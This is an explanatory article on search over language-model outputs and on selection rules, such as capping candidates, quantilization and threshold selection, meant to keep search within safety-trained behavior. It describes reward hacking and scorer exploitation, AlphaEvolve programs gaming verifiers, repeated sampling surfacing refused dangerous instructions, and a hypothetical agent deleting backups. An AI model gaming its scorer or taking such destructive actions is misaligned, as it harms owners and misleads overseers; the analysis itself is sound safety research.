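# Selection rules designed to keep language-model search within trained dispositions

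## What is search over a language model's outputs, and why can it change how the model behaves?

Search over a language model's outputs means generating several candidates and choosing one with a separate score. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) describes leading models as increasingly reliant on this practice. They generate many candidate solutions, sort them with an easily computed but noisy score, and reserve a more demanding check for the few that may be correct. Search can improve answers without retraining, but it can also bring out behavior that the model would almost never show if it answered once, including behavior that safety training had made rare. Researchers have proposed several ways of choosing among candidates that might keep the benefit and prevent the harm.

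A search has three parts. The proposer is the language model that generates the candidates. The scorer rates them, and can be a reward model (a second network that predicts human ratings), a program that runs tests, or an estimate of how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. The selection rule picks which rated candidate the system uses. In most applications the scorer only approximates what people want, which causes many of the problems with search.

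*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers rarely use an aligned model as it stands. The paper treats a search procedure as a map from one probability distribution over outputs to another. Safety training shapes the original distribution, but users see outputs drawn from the new one.

In an invented example, an agent (a language model that acts by issuing commands to a computer) must free space on a server whose disk is nearly full. Sampled once, it lists the largest directories 70% of the time, clears a temporary cache 29.9% of the time, and deletes the backups 0.1% of the time. These percentages are its base distribution, meaning the probability of each output when the proposer is sampled once, without search. The scorer counts gigabytes freed, so the listing scores 0, clearing the cache scores 5, and deleting the backups scores 200. The server's owner agrees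 with the first two scores but would score deleting the backups at −200.

### Four forms of search

Best-of-N is the simplest form of search. The system draws N candidates independently from the proposer and uses the one the scorer rates highest. With N = 10, the agent clears the cache in 96% of cases instead of 30%, because a cache-clearing command scores higher than a listing and needs to appear only once among the ten candidates. The chance that the agent deletes the backups rises from 0.1% to 1%.

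A search can also choose before an output is complete. In the blockwise method of *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), the proposer writes K continuations, or blocks, each a few tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A scorer that can rate unfinished text picks the best, and the next K continuations start from there. If a block is as long as the whole answer, this is best-of-K. Short blocks use candidates more efficiently. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods on 1,024 prompts, judging each answer by the lowest of its several rewards. Choosing among 4 continuations every 16 tokens beat choosing the best of 16 answers, each written as a single block of up to 256 tokens. The blockwise method makes up to 16 choices per answer, compared with one for best-of-K.

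Tree search keeps several unfinished attempts open and returns to whichever looks most worth extending. Many versions use the proposer's own probabilities as a prior, an initial guess about which steps deserve attention. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, built one for ordinary text. Each round starts at the current text and moves down the tree, at each point s taking the step a with the highest value of

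Q(s,a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the current estimate of the step's value, p is the proposer's probability for it, N(s) and N(s,a) count earlier visits to the point and to the step, and c is a constant. When the system reaches an unexplored point, it adds the proposer's most likely next steps as new branches, rates the point, and updates the estimates along the path to it. After a fixed number of rounds, it uses the visit counts to choose the next token. The prior p keeps the early rounds close to what the proposer would do without search. Its influence on a step shrinks as visits to that step accumulate, so with enough rounds the choice among branches depends largely on the scorer's estimates. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" on a positive note. The proposer's most likely next word was "bad", but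 the search chose "person".

Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof applies a similar formula to steps in a proof (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The proof checker Lean tests every step, so no amount of search can make it accept a false proof. Extending the search from two minutes to twelve hours of chip time per problem raised the solve rate by more than 10 percentage points on two sets of competition problems.

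Tree search carries an extra hazard for agents because it can execute actions in order to evaluate them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called LATS, in which the system samples several candidate actions, executes each one in the environment, and continues the attempt to see how it ends. It might do this for 50 to 200 rounds before it selects anything. On a live server, such a search could delete the backups to evaluate that action. Unless the search runs on a copy of the server, the selection rule can reject the deletion only after it has happened.

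The remaining form of search feeds selected outputs back to the proposer as new prompts. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each generation it picks some of the better-scoring ones, prompts a language model to modify them, and scores the new versions by running them. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the database used in this loop, which ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity, discards some when it is full, and supplies the material for later prompts.

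### Why trained dispositions are not hard limits

Trained dispositions are the tendencies, including refusals and caution, that the proposer acquired from safety training. Training adjusts a network's weights, which determine the probability of each next token. It can make a harmful output very unlikely, but the output remains possible.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that one sampled output for a given query shows a particular unwanted behavior. For many queries, this probability was below 1% but not zero, and repeated sampling sometimes produced useful instructions for dangerous substances from a query that the model refused on most attempts. If a failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each output, a user who asks once is very unlikely to see it, but a search that draws a thousand candidates will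 probably find it.

"The agent does not delete backups" therefore means that it rarely or never does so under ordinary sampling, in the kinds of context where someone checked. Search can make each part of that claim untrue.

### Three routes away from the proposer's behavior

Search can change behavior most directly by picking outputs that are rare for the proposer. The amplification factor measures how many times more probable an output is after selection than under the base distribution. With N = 100, the agent deletes the backups 9.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, an amplification factor of 95. Under best-of-N, the factor can never exceed N.

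Whether search makes a behavior more or less common depends on the scorer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They proved that best-of-N makes an unwanted behavior more common when that behavior is overrepresented among the proposer's highest-scoring outputs. Because selection amplifies this bias but doesn't create it, they look for its source in the scorer.

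A single scorer can push different behaviors in opposite directions. In an experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a reward model chose among a model's own answers, and the model was then trained on the chosen answers. Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a score, fell in 65% of runs, but sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20. Because the experiment included training, it is indirect evidence about search alone, but it counts against assuming that a good reward model makes selection harmless for every behavior.

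KL divergence measures how far selection moves the whole output distribution, as a single number. It is the average natural logarithm of the amplification factor over the outputs that selection produces, measured in nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two outputs. If the model is equally likely to produce either output and the search always returns the better one, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A rule that always deleted the backups would have a divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats.

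Because KL divergence is an average, it can be modest even when search greatly amplifies a rare and disastrous action. For the agent with N = 100, the divergence is about 1.4 nats. Roughly 1.0 of that comes from the harmless shift from listing directories to clearing the cache, and only 0.4 comes from the 95-fold rise in deleted backups.

Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, happens when selection passes the point where more of it raises the score but lowers true quality. In the server example, the average score rises from 1.7 at N = 1 to 6.8 at N = 10 and 23.6 at N = 100, while the average value to the owner rises from 1.3 to 2.8 and then falls to −14.5.

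Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the mechanism to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-rated candidate out of many is likely to have a rating that is too high. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, true quality under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows, so if it rises and then starts to fall, it does not recover. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed this rise and fall in accuracy on school mathematics problems. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026) found the same problem in models that control robots, where larger N increasingly favored candidates with over-optimistic scores.

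Repeating the search at each step can also move an agent's behavior away from the proposer's. If an agent issued fifty commands and the odds stayed the same from one command to the next, the backups would disappear in about 5% of runs without search and about 39% with best-of-10 at every command. Jones and colleagues calculate risk across many queries the same way, as one minus the product of the probabilities that each query goes well.

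Search can also change the model's behavior by changing its context, because the base distribution depends on what the proposer has in its context. Suppose that over several steps the scorer has favored commands that skip confirmation prompts and remove old files, each of them only slightly unusual. The transcript now shows an agent that deletes things without asking, and language models tend to continue a text in the same manner. In that context the probability of deleting the backups might be 5%. If the system then took one sample without any selection, it would still have a 5% chance of deleting them, and the amplification factor for that step would be 1, which doesn't reflect the effect of the earlier selections.

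Loops such as AlphaEvolve go furthest in this direction, because their prompts contain programs selected in earlier rounds. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the problem setup, for instance when a verifier checked a condition only at separate points. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve programs that got a high score from the evaluation function by returning an unexpected data type. Such results could come from selection alone, from the unusual prompts, or from both, and these observations do not show which. The claim that search changes the model's behavior by changing its prompts rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

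### The proposed rules and how to judge them

The simplest rule limits the number of candidates, so the search has few chances to find something rare. Quantilization chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of outputs, in proportion to the base distribution. Threshold selection accepts a candidate that scores above a fixed level, such as any command that frees 4 gigabytes, instead of seeking the highest score. This is a form of satisficing, or settling for good enough. Soft selection chooses a candidate at random but favors those with higher scores. Another rule penalizes candidates that the proposer would rarely produce.

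Two further proposals screen or restrict the candidates. A step classifier is a model that checks each partial output or action for safety before the search continues from it. Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the proposer may write next, so the agent could not, for example, write a command to delete anything outside the cache directory.

Two tests apply to each of these rules: whether it keeps behavior close to the proposer's, and what capability it gives up. The first test requires measuring both the KL divergence and how much the rule amplifies dangerous outputs.

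The second test matters because a main purpose of search is to find good outputs that the proposer seldom produces. Coverage, the probability the proposer gives to good answers, determines how many samples a search needs to find one. If the right repair for a fault has a probability of 1 in 200, ten candidates will include it only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues proved that coverage and the scorer's error together limit how well any selection method can do in the worst case. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that favoring typical responses is too conservative in practice, because it blocks better ones slightly outside the usual range.

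The amount of performance a tight selection rule gives up also depends on the task. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tree search usually gains 10–40% over taking the most likely output on tasks with a reliable check, such as mathematics and programming. The gain is typically marginal on open-ended tasks without one. A tight rule should therefore sacrifice the least performance when the scorer is weak, which is also when overoptimization is a greater risk.

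Keeping search close to a model's ordinary sampling behavior is safe only if that behavior is safe. If an agent deletes the backups in 30% of ordinary samples, a selection rule that exactly preserves its sampling distribution will leave that rate at 30%. Search can also improve a model's behavior. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, tree search cut the toxicity of generated text by 34% relative to direct sampling from the same model, and a rule that preserved the sampling distribution would have prevented that improvement too.

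## How much does limiting the number of candidates protect?

Capping the number of candidates means using ordinary best-of-N with N fixed at a modest number, such as 16. If the proposer produces an output once in a million samples, 16 samples will almost never contain it, however highly the scorer would rate it.

### What selection does to an output's probability

Beirami and colleagues worked out the exact distribution that best-of-N produces when no two outputs share a score. Take an output y with base probability p, and let F be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y. A single sample then scores strictly lower than y with probability F − p. Best-of-N returns y when none of the N candidates beats it and at least one of them is y. The chance that none beats it is Fᴺ, but this includes the cases in which every candidate scores lower than y, which have probability (F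 − p)ᴺ. Subtracting those cases gives

P(best-of-N returns y) = Fᴺ − (F − p)ᴺ.

For the highest-scoring output, F is 1 and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the probability that the output appears among the candidates. This probability is at most N times p. A lower-scoring output must both appear among the candidates and be selected from them, so the same limit applies. The amplification factor under best-of-N therefore cannot exceed N.

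Few outputs have their probability multiplied by anything close to the limit of N. When an output's original probability p is small, the amplification factor is about N·Fᴺ⁻¹, where F is the fraction of samples that score lower. With N = 16, only outputs in roughly the top 17% of scores become more likely, and an output with a median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. With N = 1,000, only the top 0.7% become more likely.

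Suppose a harmful output has a base probability of one in a million and the scorer rates it above everything else. Best-of-16 returns it about once in 62,500 answers, and best-of-1,000 returns it about once in 1,000.

These figures do not depend on how good the scorer is. The limit of N times p would hold even if an attacker controlled the scorer, as long as the system returns one of N independent samples unchanged. Picking the highest-scoring output from a small sample is therefore already a limited form of optimization, and the protection comes from the cap on N. A better scorer may further reduce the chance that the harmful output is chosen.

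The guarantee is useful only when N times p is small. If a fault appears in 10% of ordinary samples and the scorer rates it highest, best-of-16 returns it 81% of the time, so capping the number of candidates does almost nothing about faults that common.

### Why the KL bound is the weaker safeguard

The same reasoning gives the KL divergence. Suppose scores are continuous, and let u be an output's percentile in the proposer's own distribution of scores, from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of N lands at u with density N·uᴺ⁻¹. That density is also the amplification factor at u. Averaging its logarithm over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence, which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u works out at −1/N, so

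KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This is about 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound; researchers had often treated it as exact for any language model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof that also allows different outputs to share a score. The bound is close to the actual divergence when the proposer rarely writes the same thing twice, as with long answers, but loose for an agent choosing among a few short commands. For the server agent with N = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats, while the actual divergence is about 1.4.

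A small KL divergence protects much less against rare outputs than a small N. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats and returns a one-in-a-million harmful output at most 0.0016% of the time. Another selection rule with the same divergence could return that output about 17% of the time. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.91 nats and returns the output at most 0.1% of the time, while another rule with that divergence could return it 48% of the time. So a developer who replaces a cap on N with the corresponding KL limit loses most of the protection against rare outputs.

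Best-of-N can still strongly favor unusual outputs. Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the amplification factor itself instead of its logarithm, implies that selection makes the chosen output up to about N/2 times more probable on average, or about 8 times for N = 16 and 500 times for N = 1,000.

### How rare outputs surface as samples multiply

The limit of N times p applies to a single query, and a deployed system answers many, so a cap that looks strict for one answer can still let harmful outputs through over the life of the system. Suppose a harmful output has a base probability of one in a million on every query and always gets the top score. Over 100,000 queries, the chance that the system returns it at least once is 10% without search, 80% with best-of-16, and nearly 100% with best-of-1,000.

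The base probability also varies from query to query, and the worst queries matter most. Jones and colleagues studied how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. In most of the experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers, so they could measure very small values.

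Researchers used a small test set to forecast the risk from the worst query in a large deployment. They took the ten queries most likely to produce a harmful answer, fitted a line to their probabilities on a transformed scale, and extended it. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that the total risk across queries can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the harmful answer.

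The best-of-N formula lets us apply Jones and colleagues' result to a cap on candidates, although they did not study selection. If a typical query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output and the worst query has a 1% chance, best-of-16 can raise the worst query's chance to 15%. A developer who sets the cap based on the typical query will miss this risk.

Ordinary testing gives a poor estimate of p. If 3,000 samples contain no failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about one in 1,000. With N = 100, the failure could still appear in nearly 10% of answers. Forecasting helps, but Jones and colleagues tested it only on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, with both sets of queries drawn from the same distribution. They note that real adversaries may adapt their queries. Forecasts from only ten queries also depend on which queries are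 in the test set.

### How true quality rises and falls with N

A cap can also stop a search before overoptimization sets in. Most later work starts from the measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. For each prompt, they drew up to 60,000 candidates from a proposer with 1.2 billion parameters, used a small scorer to choose one, and checked the choice against the gold model.

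The gold score first rose with N and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve fitted

gain in gold score = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the scorer's errors catch up. They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger proposer, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

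The formula implies that setting the cap somewhat too high reduces average quality only modestly. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and vanishes at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at N = 19, or 2 nats, the gain would not vanish until N was about 8,100. At N = 148, the search would keep 83% of the best possible gain. But raising the cap from 19 to 148 also increases the limit on the probability of a rare harmful output nearly eightfold. A cap chosen for the best average quality may therefore be much too loose for safety.

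Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to outputs unlike those the scorer had learned from. For example, a scorer might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. More candidates mean more such outputs to choose from. If the scorer's only error were independent, normally distributed noise, quality would keep rising as N grew. With equal amounts of noise and real variation, half of each gain in score would be a real gain in quality at any N.

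They also compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which changes the proposer's weights to raise the score. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach similar results, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

The gold model in these experiments was a reward model, so it may have shared some of the small scorers' mistakes that people would not share. The models being scored were also too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

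Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and asked how much selection a given amount of training data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their scorers had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and searched over as many as 8,192 candidates for each of 128 prompts.

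In their theory, each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses. Picking the best of that many normally distributed values gains only about √(log M) standard deviations. They recommend letting the KL divergence grow with log M. KL divergence is roughly ln N, so a scorer trained on more comparisons can support a larger N. But the benefit grows slowly, since multiplying the data by 500, as in the experiment, increases √(log M) by only 40%.

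The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely. For the smallest scorer, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the results support very slow growth more strongly than they support this exact curve. They also don't give developers a specific value for N, because the theory depends on how much of the training data is relevant to the prompt.

### Why the best N is usually unknown

Huang and colleagues separated the two effects of N in a bound on regret, which is the gap in average true quality between a good comparison policy and the search. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and measuring quality from 0 to 1, the bound is

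regret ≲ C/N + √(N·ε²).

C, which describes coverage, is the average ratio of an output's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the proposer, taken over the comparison policy's outputs. C is large if the proposer rarely produces good answers. The coverage term, C/N, falls as N grows because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good answer.

ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the proposer's ordinary outputs. The error term, √(N·ε²), follows from the limit on amplification. Selection can make the outputs on which the scorer is wrong at most N times more common, so the average squared error on selected outputs is at most N·ε². Its square root limits how far the average score can mislead.

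The best N balances the two terms and depends on the prompt. For a prompt with C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the simplified bound is lowest at N = 100. For a second prompt with the same ε, where good answers are harder to find and C is 40, the best N is 400. For a third, where C is 5 but the scorer is less reliable on the topic and ε is 0.08, the best N is 25. Using N = 100 for all three prompts would raise the bound from 0.3 to 0.5 on the second and from 0.6 to 0.85 on the third.

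In practice, nobody knows C or ε for a new prompt. Measuring them would require true quality ratings, and a system with those ratings would not need an approximate scorer. Huang and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins, particularly for an individual prompt. HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding this turning point, also requires data on how true quality varies with the score.

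In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a given number of candidates, N, depended on the scorer and the task. With N fixed at 8,192 and the same small proposer, Phi-3-Mini, a 1.4-billion-parameter scorer lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6% compared with single samples, while a 7-billion-parameter scorer raised it by 13.1%. On harder mathematics problems, the 1.4-billion-parameter scorer made no clear difference.

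Prompts can behave differently even with the same scorer. Gao and colleagues report the answers chosen for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the search chose "A sponge". With 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which the small scorer rated much higher than the sponge and the gold model rated much lower. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes that the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. This is one run of random draws, so it does not contradict Khalaf and colleagues' result that average quality has at most one turning point. But no cap chosen from the average curve would have been right for this question.

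Difficult prompts are a particular problem for a fixed N. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyzes how the chance of accepting a bad answer on such prompts grows as the system draws more candidates. If every candidate is wrong and each independently has a 2% chance of being accepted by the scorer, the chance that at least one is accepted is 18% with 10 candidates and 87% with 100. A developer would also be most tempted to raise N on these prompts.

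Best-of-N compares better with other methods when success is measured by win rate, meaning how often the selected output is truly better than a fresh sample from the proposer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this measure and define the scorer's error as how often it puts two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any selection method, up to a logarithmic factor, which they argue helps explain its popularity. Still, the error term in their bound grows roughly in proportion to N. If the scorer misorders 1% of pairs, and we again leave out constants and logarithms, this term is 0.16 at N = 16 and reaches 1 at N = 100, where the bound no longer guarantees anything.

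Win rate is also a poor measure of rare disasters. An agent that deletes the backups once in 1,000 answers loses at most 0.1 percentage points of win rate. A scorer's average error can also be small despite a dangerous mistake. In the server example, the scorer is wrong about only one command in 1,000. Its error on that command is 400 points, but its root-mean-square error is only about 13. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound for best-of-N that grows with the scorer's largest error. The largest error is more relevant to safety than the average, but it is much harder to measure because the output that produces it may never appear in testing.

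### What a low cap costs

A low cap weakens Huang and colleagues' bound by increasing its coverage term, which doubles when the cap N is halved. With C = 40 and N = 16, that term alone is 2.5 on a scale that ends at 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. A better scorer does not remove this drawback of a low cap. Sriraman and Block proved that in some cases even a perfect scorer needs about M samples to match a policy that makes good outputs M times more probable than the proposer does.

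How much a limit on the number of candidates protects depends on how their quality varies. *From Curiosity to Caution* shows that if quality is normally distributed, choosing among N samples can improve on the average by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, whatever the selection rule. Most of that gain comes from the early candidates, but finding a rare answer takes many more. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that (1/γ)·ln(1/η) candidates are enough to include a good answer of base probability γ with probability at least 1 − η. If the proposer suggests a repair once in 200 samples, about 600 candidates give a 95% chance of seeing it.

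The table compares these benefits with the limit on a rare harmful output. Its middle two columns assume a perfect scorer.

| N | Highest possible chance of returning a one-in-a-million harmful output | Chance of beating a fresh single sample | Average gain if quality is normally distributed (standard deviations) | Chance that the candidates include a one-in-200 repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 in a million | 80% | 1.0 | 2% |
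| 16 | 16 in a million | 94% | 1.8 | 8% |
| 100 | 100 in a million | 99% | 2.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 in a million | 99.9% | 3.2 | 99% |

Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the limit on the harmful output's probability by more than 60, but the average gain by only 1.8. A cap of 16 provides a good deal of protection with little loss of quality on tasks like drafting an email or summarizing a document, where many answers are acceptable and some are a little better. But when an unusual fault has only one correct repair, the same cap removes most of the benefit search could have provided.

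The main objection to relying on a cap is that it treats harmless and harmful rare outputs alike. If the right repair and the deletion of the backups each have a base probability of one in 10,000, they are equally likely to appear among the candidates at every N, and lowering N makes both less likely to appear. A defender of the cap could reply that it is there for cases in which the scorer fails to tell them apart. But the system cannot identify those cases in advance, so it has to give up rare repairs even where the scorer would have chosen correctly.

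*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows why a large N can be unsafe even if a safety filter is added and the search chooses the highest scorer among the candidates that pass. Any real filter passes some unsafe outputs by mistake. A larger N makes such an output more likely to appear among the candidates, and it also intensifies the competition on score, which an unsafe output may win. The paper constructs a case with two possible outputs in which the filter wrongly passes an unsafe one of base probability ε. In this case, (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) candidates are enough for the search to choose the unsafe output with probability at least 1 − δ.

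The same formula gives the number of candidates needed to find a rare good answer. If the filter wrongly passes an unsafe output that the proposer writes once in 1,000 samples, and the search ranks that output highest, about 3,000 candidates give a 95% chance of choosing it. A search with a filter can therefore use more candidates than one without, but it still needs a cap.

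## What is gained by choosing at random among good candidates, or taking the first good enough one?

Best-of-N always returns the top-scoring candidate, so it can select an output because the scorer badly overrates it. Quantilization (a random choice from the top fraction q) and threshold selection (the first candidate above a fixed score) give no extra preference to the highest scorer among the candidates that qualify. For the server agent, either rule can treat a command that frees 200 gigabytes by deleting the backups as no better than one that frees 5 by clearing a cache.

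### What quantilization guarantees

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization in 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes it as a way to make satisficing precise. A quantilizer ranks all possible outputs by score and keeps the best ones until their combined base probability reaches q. It then picks one at random, in proportion to base probability. With q = 1, this is the same as sampling the proposer once. As q approaches 0, the quantilizer returns the highest-scoring output the proposer can produce.

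The rule keeps outputs with a total base probability of q and samples among them in proportion to their base probabilities. An output with base probability p therefore ends up with probability p/q if it is in the top fraction and zero if it is not. An output that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability, which is less than p/q, so the amplification factor never exceeds 1/q.

That cap limits the harm from a mistake in the score. An output's error is its score minus its true value, and we assume for now that this is never negative, so the scorer may overrate outputs but never underrates them. The average error after selection is the sum, over all outputs, of each output's new probability times its error. No new probability is more than 1/q times the old one, so this average is at most 1/q times the average for single samples. For the server agent, deleting the backups has an error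 of 400 and a base probability of 0.1%, which makes the average error for single samples 0.4. With q = 0.1, the average after selection can be at most 4, and it is exactly 4 because the deletion falls in the top tenth.

An older objection to satisficing is that an agent that only needs a good result might hand the task to a program that seeks the best possible one, since that would also suffice. MIRI answers that such delegation would be bizarre under a sensible base distribution. If the proposer generates such an output once in a million samples, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns it at most once in 100,000 runs.

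### Why the guarantee is the best available

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better in the worst case. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem, which assumes the developer knows that hidden costs are never negative and knows their average h under the base distribution, but not which outputs have them.

Every selection rule has an output whose probability it increases by the largest factor, 1/q. If that output has base probability p, an adversary can give it a hidden cost of h/p and give every other output none. The average hidden cost under the base distribution is then h, as the developer believes, but the average after selection is (p/q)·(h/p), or h/q. So no rule whose largest amplification factor is 1/q can guarantee an average hidden cost below h/q. Quantilization guarantees an average of at most h/q, and it gets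 the highest average score possible without amplifying any output by more than 1/q, because it amplifies the best-scoring outputs by that factor until their probabilities add up to 1.

A rule that returns an output the proposer would never write has no guarantee, because the adversary can make that output arbitrarily harmful without changing the proposer's average harm. Carey notes that when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, each action has probability zero, so any rule that settles on one fixed action loses its guarantee. Text is not continuous, but a particular long answer can have such a low base probability that a rule that always returns it has almost no guarantee either.

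The worst-case assumption also explains why a quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists a 2023 question by Alex Altair asking why quantilizers don't cut it off. If the scorer's errors could be anywhere, cutting off the top lowers the average score and gives no extra protection. Cutting it off can help if the developer knows that the worst errors are there. For example, discarding the top 0.1% of the server agent's commands would remove the deletion. But the theorem assumes that nobody knows where the errors are.

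### How selective a quantilizer can afford to be

The guaranteed true value is the average score in the top fraction q minus h/q. A smaller q raises both terms, so the best q depends on how quickly scores improve toward the top. For the server agent, the guaranteed value is 1.3 at q = 1, 2.6 at q = 0.5 and 4.3 at q = 0.3, but it falls to about 3 at q = 0.1 and −15.5 at q = 0.01. At q = 0.3 the rule has already removed all the useless listings, so a smaller q only replaces cache-clearing commands with deletions.

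Finding this point requires estimating h, which comes mostly from rare disasters that testing can miss. A tester who reviews 1,000 commands has a 37% chance of not seeing the deletion, and a tiny q would then look safe.

It also matters how large the scorer's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a score that correlates with the true goal but has heavy-tailed errors, where extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. If the correlation is ρ, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent for a reward model, that limit is just under one half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The effect is very weak when the errors are normally distributed.

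*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports simulations in which best-of-N chose among up to 65,536 candidates, each scored by the sum of its true value and an independent error. The true value of the chosen candidate kept rising with N when the errors were normally distributed, but never rose clearly above zero when they came from the Lévy distribution, which has an extremely heavy tail. Quantilization does not repair such a scorer, but at a given q it selects equally far into the tail however many candidates are drawn. Drawing more only makes the quantilizer more exact.

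### Choosing from the top of a limited sample

No system can rank everything a language model might write, so the practical version draws N candidates, keeps the k with the highest scores, and picks one of those with equal probability. An output with base probability p appears Np times on average among the candidates, and the system returns each appearance with probability at most 1/k. Selection can therefore make an output at most N/k times as likely as it was under the base model, compared with N times for best-of-N.

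With N = 100 and k = 10, the cap is 10 instead of 100. If quality is normally distributed and the scorer is perfect, the average gain over a single sample falls from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.7. The loss is much greater when only one rare answer is correct. If a correct repair appears once in 200 samples on average, best-of-100 returns it 39% of the time, while choosing at random from the top ten returns it about 5% of the time, because the system usually discards the repair even after ranking it first.

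Best-of-10 has the same cap of 10 and finds the repair equally often. It gains 1.5 standard deviations, about 0.2 less than randomizing, but needs only a tenth as many candidates. When quality varies smoothly, then, most of the protection comes from the lower cap, which a developer can get by drawing fewer candidates.

Random choice helps more when many outputs are good enough and a few are overrated. Best-of-N needs several candidates before it is fairly certain to clear the cache, but each additional candidate also raises the chance that one of them is the deletion. The owner's average value under best-of-N peaks at 3.2, with N = 6, while a quantilizer with q = 0.3 reaches 4.3.

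### Taking the first candidate that passes

Threshold selection samples candidates one at a time and returns the first that scores above the threshold, so it needs no ranking. Suppose a fraction q of the proposer's outputs pass, and a particular passing output has probability p. The system returns that output on the first draw with probability p, on the second with probability (1 − q)p, on the third with probability (1 − q)²p, and so on, for a total of p/q. Threshold selection is therefore exactly quantilization, with q equal to the pass rate, and it takes 1/q draws on average. An agent that accepts any command freeing at least 4 gigabytes is a quantilizer with q = 0.3, and it needs between three and four draws on average.

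With quantilization the developer chooses q and the quality of the result varies with the task, whereas a threshold fixes the minimum score and lets q vary. Most candidates pass on an easy prompt, so the output stays close to ordinary behavior. The same threshold selects much more strongly on a hard prompt, because few candidates pass.

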